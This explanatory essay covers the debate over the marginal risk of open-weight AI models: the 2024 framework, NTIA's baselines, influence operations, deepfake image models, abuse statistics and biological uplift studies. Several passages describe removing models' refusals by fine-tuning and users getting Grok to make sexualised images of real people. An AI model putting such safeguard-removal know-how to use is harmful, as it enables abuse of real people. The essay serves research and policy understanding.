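# Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues on the marginal risk of open foundation models

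## The dispute over open weights and the paper of February 2024

In the debate over open-weight AI models, marginal risk is the risk of misuse that an open release adds beyond a stated baseline. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users can reach the model only through the developer's service or a partner's. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring marginal risk to judge open release, and concluded that earlier research had not established this risk for most kinds of misuse. They call open-weight models "open foundation models". A foundation model learns from broad data and can serve many purposes.

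Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, had by then been writing about the subject for a year, partly in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, which they later renamed AI as Normal Technology. Kapoor shared first authorship with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University. The project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), lists 25 authors from 16 organisations. A few of these organisations, such as Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, release open models.

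### Weights and the events of 2023

Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Training a large model can cost millions of dollars, but Seger, Dreksler and colleagues noted in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that the finished weights usually fit in a file of less than 256 gigabytes. Anyone with the file can copy it, run the model, or train it further on new data. This further training, called fine-tuning, can add abilities or remove the refusals the developer built in. A developer who regrets releasing the weights can take down the download page but cannot recall copies that others already have.

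In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model offered to approved researchers. Within about a week someone leaked the weights to the message board 4chan, and Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) described a revived argument over open and closed research. Later that year, Seger and her co-authors made the fullest case for caution. They argued that publishing ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers, but that publishing highly capable models would probably help attackers more, since attackers can disable safeguards while fixes are slow to make and may never reach existing copies. They did not think the models existing at the time had crossed the threshold for the most extreme risks, but they thought some future ones would be too dangerous to open, at least at first.

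President Biden took no side in his executive order of 30 October 2023, which gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on models with widely available weights (Federal Register, 2023). In January 2025 a new order directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new administration's policy (Federal Register, 2025).

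Narayanan and Kapoor had joined the debate days after the leak. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that slightly weaker models had been public for years without a documented case of malicious use, apart from one research study. They argued that if there were still no reports over the next few months, people should rethink the risk. They took no position at that point on whether developers should release weights.

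In autumn 2023, the day after the executive order, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani published *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, which opposed licensing and developer liability and recommended defending the likely targets of misuse. They wrote that automated tools for finding software flaws had historically favoured defenders, adding, "There's no reason to think AI will be different." In December, a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, called the evidence of marginal risk "quite limited" for many kinds of misuse, with sexual imagery of real people and of children as the exception. The accompanying post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, went a little further, calling the evidence on biosecurity and cybersecurity "overstated".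 It also called for investment in early warning indicators.

### What counts as open, and what openness changes

The paper of February 2024 uses a deliberately simple definition, under which a model is open if its weights are widely available and closed otherwise. The developer of an open model need not publish the training data or code, and may exclude some users (by age, for instance) or forbid some uses in the licence. The authors call this division "reductive, but useful", because most worries about open models arise once a developer gives up exclusive control of the weights.

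They list five properties that set open models apart:

- Access is broader, since restrictions on who may download a model are hard to enforce.
- Users can customise the model much more deeply, and can fine-tune away its safeguards.
- Users can run and adapt the model on their own hardware, so that a hospital or bank need not send confidential data to anyone.
- The developer cannot withdraw the model after release.
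- The developer cannot, by default, see or moderate what people do with it, although companies that host models for others may be able to help.

The benefits come from the same properties as the risks. People who hold a model's weights can decide for themselves what it may do, instead of leaving that to the developer. The authors attach no caveat to this benefit, though it is hard to separate from the ability to remove safeguards. They qualify the other benefits. Local fine-tuning helps companies build new applications, but open developers rarely see the user feedback that closed developers use to improve their models. Scientists need weights to study a model's internal workings and to keep experiments repeatable, since a company can retire a closed model, though many questions also require the training data, which often stays private. Outsiders can examine an open model for faults, but the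 weights don't show the labour or energy that went into it.

Open models can help competition by letting smaller firms build products without depending on one supplier, and a variety of customised models makes it less likely that all of them fail in the same way. But training the Llama 2 family would have cost around $6 million at the cloud prices of February 2024, and open weights do little about concentration among chip makers and computing providers. The authors call the size of the economic benefits "largely undocumented". They therefore find evidence lacking on both benefits and risks, though they press the point much harder on risks.

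### The baseline and the six steps

Marginal risk has no meaning without a baseline to compare the open model with. The December brief used two baselines, closed models and existing technologies such as search engines, and the paper allows for others. The choice of baseline can determine the result, but the paper gives no rule for making it. A model that only repeats Wikipedia's information on a virus adds no risk compared with web search. If the baseline is a closed model, the result depends on how well that model's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they do, since researchers had already broken them. An analyst could also compare each new open model with the previous one, but then each release might add little risk while the total rose.

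The framework has six steps, which the authors adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The appendix gives an example, a step-by-step assessment of Julian Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails tailored to their recipients.

The analyst begins with *threat identification*, which means naming the misuse vector (one specific way of doing harm), who would do it, and with what resources. Hazell did this clearly, describing low-skilled attackers who plan a campaign and have a language model do the writing. A state intelligence service would use other methods, so it would need a separate analysis.

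The next step is *existing risk*, the harm that spear phishing does without any open model. Hazell gave examples of successful scams but didn't estimate their total effect on society, so there is no baseline for measuring an increase. *Existing defences* are what already stops such emails, chiefly spam filters and the protections in browsers and operating systems. Hazell described some defences without much analysis of how well they work. In the December brief, the authors argue that the danger usually lies in the malware attached to the email, while the text is harmless. This is a fair point about malware, but it applies less to an email that persuades someone to make a payment or give up a password.

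In the fourth step, the analyst looks for *evidence of marginal risk*. For spear phishing, this could be, for example, evidence that emails written with open models get past filters that stop human-written ones. Hazell offered no such analysis. The fifth step, *ease of defence*, covers how far new or improved defences, including those that use AI, could counter the added risk. Hazell discussed some of these but again did not test how robust existing defences are. Finally, the analyst states the *uncertainty and assumptions* behind the conclusion. Hazell's argument depended on existing defences failing, and it would be weaker if scam emails were already cheap to write without AI. He examined neither point explicitly.

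### Seven earlier studies

The authors chose one earlier study for each of seven misuse vectors and scored it on every step. For cybersecurity, they chose the paper by Seger and colleagues and assessed only the part on cyberattacks.

| Misuse vector | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Evidence of marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | full | partial | none | none | partial | none |
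| Cybersecurity | partial | none | partial | none | partial | none |
| Disinformation | full | partial | none | none | partial | full |
| Biosecurity | full | none | partial | none | none | none |
| Voice-cloning scams | full | partial | partial | partial | partial | full |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | full | partial | none | partial | partial | none |
| Child sexual abuse material | full | full | full | full | full | full |

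Six of the seven studies were incomplete. The largest gaps were in the most important step, the evidence of marginal risk, which four studies lacked entirely. Musser's disinformation study showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not establish whether the propaganda works or what it costs to distribute. Kapoor and colleagues think distribution is the larger expense. Seger's team described AI-written malware in broad terms and made no comparison with web search or with closed models whose safeguards had failed.

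Only the study of child sexual abuse material, by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, covered every step. As a baseline, they found that less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, and documented how users had disabled its watermarking. They also described new harms, such as the extra work for investigators who must pick out real children from a growing number of synthetic images.

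Kapoor and colleagues caution that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but that it cannot demonstrate a marginal risk on its own. For example, the study of intimate imagery fell short on five of the six steps, yet they found a considerable marginal risk in that area themselves.

The exercise also has a weakness. One study per vector is a small sample for judging a literature, and the authors did not require those studies to have compared open models with anything. The voice-cloning paper dates from 2019, before most of the models in dispute existed. For biosecurity, at least, they could also cite two experiments from January 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet.

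### Two cases worked through

The authors applied the framework themselves to two misuse vectors and reached opposite results.

Automated vulnerability detection is the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them. But both sides have long had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs until it fails. Defenders also have layered security and bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this purpose, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models.

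A closed model did not look like much of an obstacle to attackers either. Security engineers routinely look for flaws, so a company monitoring its users would struggle to tell attack from defence. To illustrate this, the authors pasted a function from Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, into ChatGPT and Llama 2 and asked each for the vulnerabilities. Someone had recently found that the function copies data into a block of memory without checking that the data will fit. This mistake, known as a buffer overflow, can let an attacker run their own code. Both models identified it.

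This was a limited test, consisting of a direct question about one short function already known to be faulty. It showed that ChatGPT's safeguards did not block the request, which was the point in dispute. It did not show how well either model could find unknown flaws in a large program or turn a flaw into a working attack.

On this basis the authors judged the marginal risk to be currently low. They expected AI to help defenders at least as much as attackers, citing Google's use of language models to extend its fuzzing of open-source software, and argued that defenders have better access to their own systems. They said their judgement assumes that defenders will continue to have better access to the best detection tools and will invest in using them, and that the balance between offence and defence will not "change dramatically as the capabilities of models improve". These are large assumptions,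 and the last comes close to assuming that the marginal risk of any future model will also be low. The judgement covers only the detection of vulnerabilities. The authors treated writing malware as a separate threat that needs its own analysis, and criticised other researchers for conflating the two. Open models of 2026 that both find and exploit flaws challenge these assumptions much more than Llama 2 could.

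Their second case was digitally altered intimate imagery, sexual images of real people made without their consent. This too predates foundation models. People had used Photoshop to make such images for years, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. Existing defences mainly targeted distribution. For example, the non-profit Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images across platforms.

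Here, though, the authors found a clear difference from both baselines. An open image model fine-tuned on a particular person makes the work far easier for a non-expert than Photoshop does. Users can also easily circumvent the guardrails on open models, whereas developers of closed models can enforce restrictions. There were already victims, and the authors concluded that the marginal risk was considerable and that good defences were hard to find.

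Kapoor and colleagues accepted that open weights had done serious harm here, but did not conclude that developers should stop releasing image models. They considered nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a capability out of most hands by restricting who can build, release or use it, "generally not feasible" because many of these models run on a phone or laptop. They looked for the remedy mostly downstream, in action against the distribution of models tailored for making such images, and of the images themselves, though they doubted how well new laws would work on anonymous or encrypted channels. The December brief makes a related objection to licensing, that a rule aimed at models that take enormous computing power to train would miss image models, which take far less. The harm continued to grow after 2024.

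### Limits, recommendations and the burden of proof

The authors state what their framework leaves out. It has no method for weighing marginal risk against marginal benefit, or for counting what society loses when a developer withholds a model, so it cannot by itself settle whether to release one. It covers known kinds of misuse and cannot account for "unknown unknowns". It can show that model developers and social media platforms need to act together, but it cannot make them do so. In a footnote, the authors also set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over, calling them speculative, so the paper does not answer readers who worry about open weights mainly for that reason.

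Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues recommend that policymakers fund research into the risks of open models and keep it independent of the companies that build them. If that research reduces the uncertainty and shows marginal risks large enough to warrant concern, governments can consider further steps, such as hardening the targets of attack. In the meantime, governments should check how proposed rules would affect open developers. Strict liability for downstream harm and a duty to watermark everything a model produces would both be difficult for these developers to bear, because they have little ability to monitor or prevent what users do.

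Requiring evidence before intervention puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. This is in tension with one of the five properties of open models that the paper lists, that nobody can withdraw a model after release. Evidence that arrives after release comes too late for that model, which is why Seger and colleagues wanted rigorous assessment beforehand. The early warning indicators that Kapoor and Narayanan had asked for in December would partly answer this objection if someone built them and acted on them.

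Relatively few of the paper's statements about misuse are flat assertions. The authors assert that open image models had added considerable risk of fake intimate imagery and that, given their assumptions, the added risk from automated vulnerability detection was low at the time. For biosecurity, disinformation, spear phishing and voice cloning, they assert only that existing studies had not demonstrated a marginal risk. Because that claim is about the research available in early 2024, a later attack would not refute it, and nobody can cite it as a finding that the risk was small.

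Their writing for general readers keeps to this distinction less strictly. The word "overstated" in the December post is a judgement about the risk evidence itself, and the October remark about vulnerability tools is close to a forecast. In a plain-language summary published by Princeton Engineering (2024) in May 2024, the authors reported "very little evidence" that open language models could help bad actors more than closed ones. They also expected the gap in ability between open and closed models to narrow or close. Any judgement made with Llama 2 in mind would then need revisiting. The authors allowed for this in the paper, where they expected the risk to change along with the models and society's defences.

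## Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and documented misuse, 2024 and 2025

The February 2024 paper proposed a way to measure the risk of open weights. In essays over the next fourteen months, Narayanan and Kapoor went further and argued that restricting access to models is mostly the wrong way to prevent misuse. During the same period, open models became much more capable, and evidence of their misuse accumulated.

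### Defences outside the model

In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property*. They observe that the harm in an output usually depends on what someone does with it, which is information the model doesn't have. They repeat the December 2023 brief's point that the danger in a phishing email usually lies outside its text, in the attachment or linked page. The attacker never has to give the model either of these, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

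They make the same argument about disinformation, citing research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could ask a strictly truthful model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context separately.

They conclude that the main defences belong downstream, where attackers use the output. They also want testers to find out what the strongest attackers could do with a model, so that defenders get a warning. Testers should stop asking whether someone can misuse it, since the answer is always yes. Outsiders should lead this work, because a developer has little reason to look for a dangerous use that it cannot prevent.

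On this view, keeping weights private may not make much difference to safety. But in the essay Narayanan and Kapoor also identify an advantage of closed models that the argument about context does not undermine. A company that runs its own model can review hundreds of queries from one account, recognise a pattern of abuse and suspend the user. They consider this far easier than building safety into the model, though they had no reliable evidence of how well it worked because developers disclosed so little.

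The essay originally listed intimate imagery of real people as an exception to its rule, until a reader objected that a model cannot tell whether the person in the picture consented. In a correction, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed, but conceded that refusing to make any nude images is acceptable, whereas refusing to write any emails is not, and that developers can try to enforce such a refusal "at least for closed models". The usefulness of a safeguard inside the model therefore depends on how much legitimate use it blocks. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues more generally that some protections work best in the model and others outside it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

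### Nonproliferation and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to government policy in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue against nonproliferation, in which they include export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open weights.

They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that many organisations publish their code, data and training methods. States and rich companies can easily afford even the most expensive training, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost for everyone else. Governments would therefore need unprecedented international coordination and increasingly harsh enforcement to keep a restriction working, while criminals could ignore a licensing rule. A country that relied on such restrictions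 would be badly prepared when someone leaked a model's weights or trained a new one. Restriction would also concentrate the market, so many applications would be built on the same model and share its flaws, much as computers running Windows fell to the same worms in the 2000s.

Instead of nonproliferation, they propose resilience, meaning that society prepares to limit the damage when harm occurs, whatever its source. Most of the measures they list have little to do with open weights, such as setting up early warning systems, protecting whistleblowers and helping defenders adopt AI. They put open releases in a separate group of measures that would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue this group "cautiously" and to be ready to change course. They also list the release of an open-weight model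 among the shocks that a resilient society must withstand. Their support for open weights is more conditional than their criticism of nonproliferation might suggest.

The argument's weak point is its claim about cost. Although matching last year's best model keeps getting cheaper, building a new leading model has become more expensive. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, cites an estimate of $191 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini, and a projection of more than $1 billion for the most expensive model by 2027. The panel calls such costs an insurmountable barrier for many companies, academics and states. Only a few organisations can therefore produce the newest capabilities, and an attacker with little money has to wait for one of them to publish its model or for costs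 to fall. Restrictions that erode after a year or two still delay such attackers for that long, but whether the delay justifies the restrictions depends on how defenders use it.

### The US government takes up marginal risk

On 30 July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published the report on open weights that President Biden had ordered. It had received 332 public comments, and many of the commenters recommended marginal risk as the standard. They included Bommasani and colleagues, as well as Meta, Microsoft and GitHub, which had commercial reasons to favor it. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on biological threats, also recommended it, citing Kapoor's paper.

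NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) recommends monitoring open weights while preparing to act, rather than restricting or promoting them. The agency found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It called for research, audits (compulsory ones if appropriate), and a set of risk indicators with thresholds. It also asked the government to track the capability lag, the time open models take to match closed ones. The government could then restrict access to some models if the evidence justified it. Kapoor and colleagues had made similar recommendations, but they put more emphasis on hardening the targets of attack than on limiting the models.

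NTIA also settled the choice of baseline, which the paper had left open. It counts a risk as marginal only if the risk is (1) greater with open weights than with closed ones, (2) greater than the risk from other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models, and (3) greater than the risk from open weights that developers have already released. The agency included the last comparison because nobody can withdraw those earlier weights, so a restriction can only affect future models. It added that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. It also admitted that the evidence needed to justify a restriction might arrive only after a dangerous model was released.

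### Small steps that add up

NTIA's last comparison moves the baseline forward with every release, which leads to the main criticism of marginal risk. Bengio's panel reported a broad consensus that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness, but warned of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which each release adds only a little risk and the total becomes unacceptable without any single decision looking wrong. The panel wrote that to prevent this, companies or regulators must first decide how much risk they will tolerate and keep that threshold stable.

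If a regulator allowed any release that added no more than 5% to existing risk, ten models in a row could each add 3% to the risk left by the one before, and together they would raise risk by about 34%. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Release | Added to the previous level | Total above the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 | 3% | 16% |
| 7 | 3% | 23% |
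| 10 | 3% | 34% |

All ten releases pass, and together they raise the risk by 34%, since 1.03 multiplied by itself ten times is about 1.34.

A defender of the framework can reply that the regulator should compare every model with the situation before the first release, in which case the second model would already fail. This works only if the regulator freezes the baseline at a particular date. "Closed models" and "existing technology", the two baselines Kapoor and colleagues used most, both change over time. If closed models become more dangerous every year and open models follow just behind them, each open model will show almost no added risk when it is released, however far the total has risen.

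A frozen baseline also has a problem, because it attributes the full 34% to the tenth model when most of it comes from nine earlier models that nobody can withdraw. Blocking the tenth would prevent only the small increase it adds. NTIA's moving baseline correctly estimates how much risk a refusal would prevent, while a frozen baseline shows how much risk a series of approvals adds in total. A regulator needs both, along with a ceiling on the total. With a ceiling of 20%, for example, it would approve six models and stop the seventh. The ceiling cannot be derived from marginal risk, because it is a judgement about how much harm society should accept.

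The example also assumes that defences stay as they are. If they improved enough to remove 3% of the risk after each release, the total would hardly change. Bengio's panel also makes this point, which is the best argument for resilience. But defences would have to improve this much in each area of misuse separately. No one can measure the risk of phishing, for example, to within 3%, so in practice each increase would be too small to detect.

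Later writers have found the same weakness in practice. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises a developer's release test as a "moving target" without external oversight. It also notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* endorsed marginal risk but found that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with the baselines. It reserves the most intensive scrutiny for open models that exceed the best closed ones, a standard that also rises as closed models improve.

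### Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Meta released the first Llama 3 models on 18 April 2024 and Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, on 23 July. Meta presented that version as a rival to the leading closed models, sixteen months after OpenAI released GPT-4. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek reported results close to those of o1, a closed model that OpenAI had previewed just over four months earlier.

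Such intervals are only a rough measure of the capability lag, because they rely on the developers' own comparisons and start when a closed model became public, which may be months after its developer had it working. But other assessments also suggest that the lag is short. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute describes the open models of summer 2025 as "knocking on the door" of the most advanced closed ones. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, published in November 2025, put the lag at less than a year.

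The two releases support one part of the case against nonproliferation, that a single government cannot control the supply of open models. The largest Llama 3.1 model fits on a USB stick, and someone reportedly leaked it before Meta's official release. R1 came from China, where the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips since 2022, and an American licensing law would not have bound its developer.

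The Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 releases are much weaker evidence that restriction by several governments would fail, since nobody had tried it. Meta and DeepSeek chose to publish their weights, and few other organisations could have built comparable models at the time. A short lag between closed and open models means that whatever a closed model makes possible will soon be available without monitoring or enforceable safeguards. The releases don't show whether people then do more damage, which only evidence of misuse can establish.

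The evidence of misuse is patchy. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2025 of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI. Open models make the problem worse because no company sees the queries, so investigators have to infer how the models were used from what they find online. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) noted that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not occurred, and warned against taking this as evidence of safety. That warning is a little too strong, because two years without a catastrophe are some evidence about the safety of Llama 3, though very little about the safety of a more capable successor.

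### Influence operations

The best-documented case of political misuse is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites that the security company Recorded Future identified in early March 2024, about six weeks before Llama 3 came out. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* reports that the network was already using language models to copy, translate and slant articles from real newspapers. The network published more than 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. In May 2024 the operators registered 120 new sites aimed at the US elections. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that the new AI-written content had received little or no amplification on social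 media by early June.

By 2025 the network was probably running its own models. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) names two likely candidates, both versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that other developers had modified to remove its refusals. The identification is based on three clues. One article still contained generated text about the model's training cutoff. The network's operator, John Mark Dougan, had spoken publicly about an uncensored Llama model, and a television interview showed a script on his screen that runs models locally. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the servers.

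CopyCop set up more than 300 sites in 2025 and began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Recorded Future considers its impact significant because its planted stories regularly attract high engagement and have occasionally entered mainstream politics. But those stories are mostly deepfakes, forged dossiers and fake interviews, which friendly influencers spread. The rewritten news articles mainly make the sites look genuine. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own stories or received mentions on social media. The analysts found CopyCop's methods broadly unchanged. They think the local models were probably a handicap, because the models followed instructions poorly and left telltale text in the articles.

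Propagandists have also used closed models. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that were using its models, and that none seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by doing so. The main difference is that OpenAI could close the accounts, while nobody can cut CopyCop off from Llama. The marginal risk for influence operations therefore looks real but small. This fits the view of Kapoor and colleagues that distributing disinformation is harder for propagandists than writing it. However, the evidence is limited to counts of sites and engagement, which cannot show whether anyone changed their mind.

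Criminals also use open models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models on public repositories, cites earlier research that found malicious services running on such models.

### Intimate imagery and child abuse material

The evidence has become stronger in the area where Kapoor and colleagues had already found a considerable marginal risk. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched two large model repositories for open image models fine-tuned to depict a particular real person. They found almost 35,000, nearly all on Civitai, and these models had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the roughly 2,000 they examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Some were celebrities, and others were Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

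Most of these versions use low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good consumer graphics card. The base models were Stable Diffusion and Flux, and uploads accelerated after Flux was released in August 2024.

For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images. They judged each version's purpose from its name, description and tags, many of which advertised sexual use although Civitai's rules forbade it. Their figures measure the supply of tools, not how many images people made or how many women they harmed, because one download can produce any number of images or none. The researchers also could not count versions that people share privately.

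Open models mostly compare badly with closed ones here. Like Kapoor's team in 2024, Hawkins and colleagues note that the filters on closed models often make such images harder to produce. Bengio's panel cites several studies that attribute a significant increase in intimate imagery and child abuse material to the open release of models such as Stable Diffusion. But filters only help if the developer chooses to enforce them. In January 2026, users of the social network X got Grok, a chatbot with a closed image generator, to produce large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women and, in some cases, children. Its developer, xAI, tightened the restrictions after a public outcry, and could do so for every user at once because the model was closed.

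The longest series of figures on child abuse material comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before. Videos alone rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs* (2026). The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) places 65% of the videos in the most extreme category and notes that offenders can fine-tune models on photographs of real abuse.

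The increase continued in 2026. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF counted 6,310 images in the first half of the year, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Over a similar period, 420 children contacted a British removal service about sexual images of themselves that they believed to be fake or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). The IWF totals include only what its analysts found, and they combine the output of open and closed models. They show that the harm is growing, but the case against open models in particular rests on how easily those models can be fine-tuned and on the studies that traced images to them.

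In May 2025, Civitai announced that it would remove all models depicting real people, as Hawkins and colleagues recorded in an update to *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. Removal doesn't affect copies people had already downloaded, but Bengio's panel thinks that removal from the main platforms is enough to stop many casual abusers. According to InternetUA, British law prohibits adapting a model to produce child abuse material, or distributing such a model. On 2 December 2026, an EU ban began to apply to nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and to AI-generated child abuse material.

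These measures are close to the downstream remedy Kapoor and colleagues suggested in 2024, and they leave general-purpose image models available. The British rules amount to nonproliferation for one narrow class of models that have no legitimate use. The rules are easier to enforce against hosting platforms and app sellers than against someone who fine-tunes a general model on a home computer and keeps the result private.

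## Biosecurity: what studies of uplift found from 2023 to 2026

Evidence on AI-assisted biological attacks comes mostly from uplift studies, because investigators can't count such attacks the way they can count fake images and propaganda sites. These experiments compare how well people do a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without a model.

### The study that Kapoor and colleagues assessed

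The biosecurity study that Kapoor and colleagues scored against their six steps was *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, by Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023). The researchers recruited 17 people in the Boston area, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants played terrorists who openly stated their aim of obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because existing immunity makes it unlikely to cause another pandemic.

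Participants spent one to three hours questioning two versions of Llama 2. Meta's own version almost always refused. The other, which developers had fine-tuned to remove its refusals, nearly always tried to help, and all but one participant found it much more useful. Nobody gathered enough information to obtain the virus, though one participant came very close. Removing the refusals cost about $200, compared with around $5 million to train the original model.

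Gopal and colleagues were mainly concerned with future models. The requests were plainly malicious, so Meta's version could represent a future model with near-perfect safeguards. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of a sufficiently capable model would spread its dangerous abilities, however good its safeguards were.

Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence of marginal risk in this study, for two reasons. It had no group that used only the internet, so it could not show that a model adds anything to a search engine. It also assumed that users would not get around the safeguards of closed models. The study gives some support to the second objection, since Meta's version could give the same information to anyone who worked hard enough to get past its refusals.

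Gopal's team had anticipated the first objection, that the information was available elsewhere. They accepted this, but argued that a model makes the information quicker to find and easier for a non-expert to understand. This is plausible, but testing it would have required a comparison with people who used the internet without a model.

### Two comparisons with the internet

Two experiments in early 2024 made that comparison. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 12 teams of three researchers to plan a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had an unnamed language model. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks.

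Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9. Teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to serve as the basis for an effective attack. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The result therefore partly reflects safeguards, which users can remove from an open-weight model.

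OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group used the internet alone, and half also had GPT-4. They answered questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, in sessions of up to five hours. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, and neither gain was statistically significant. The experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask, but only they had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse questions, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

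RAND's non-significant result does not show that models provide no uplift. The p-value means that if models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in 64% of such experiments. It is not the probability that models make no difference. RAND's published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better, so the data are compatible with a gain of more than a fifth over the internet-only score. An experiment of this size would reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 points or more.

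OpenAI's experiment was similarly limited and could detect only very large effects. The company also made many comparisons, which required a stricter test of significance for each. It acknowledged in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, the difference would have been significant. OpenAI took the results to mean that GPT-4 without refusals may help experts find information about biological threats. It added that in this field, missing a real danger may be far worse than a false alarm.

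Kapoor and colleagues cited both experiments as finding that language models do not "significantly increase" access to the information needed for an attack. This is statistically correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean that any increase was small, which neither experiment established. Walsh (2024) made a related criticism in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, arguing that RAND's conclusion about the risk of an attack may have gone too far because its experiment tested only planning.

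### Better models, on the computer and in the laboratory

In 2025 a developer's own trials contributed to stronger safeguards for the first time in this series of studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published trials (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In 2024, Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 among 30 experts. In its later trials, participants did 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4 as without a model, and 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4.

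Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections. They also note that earlier uplift studies had few participants, sometimes only eight to ten, so the ratios are rough.

Zhang's team ran a larger trial in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices with access to several leading models of mid-2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts without models for four of the problem sets, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them.

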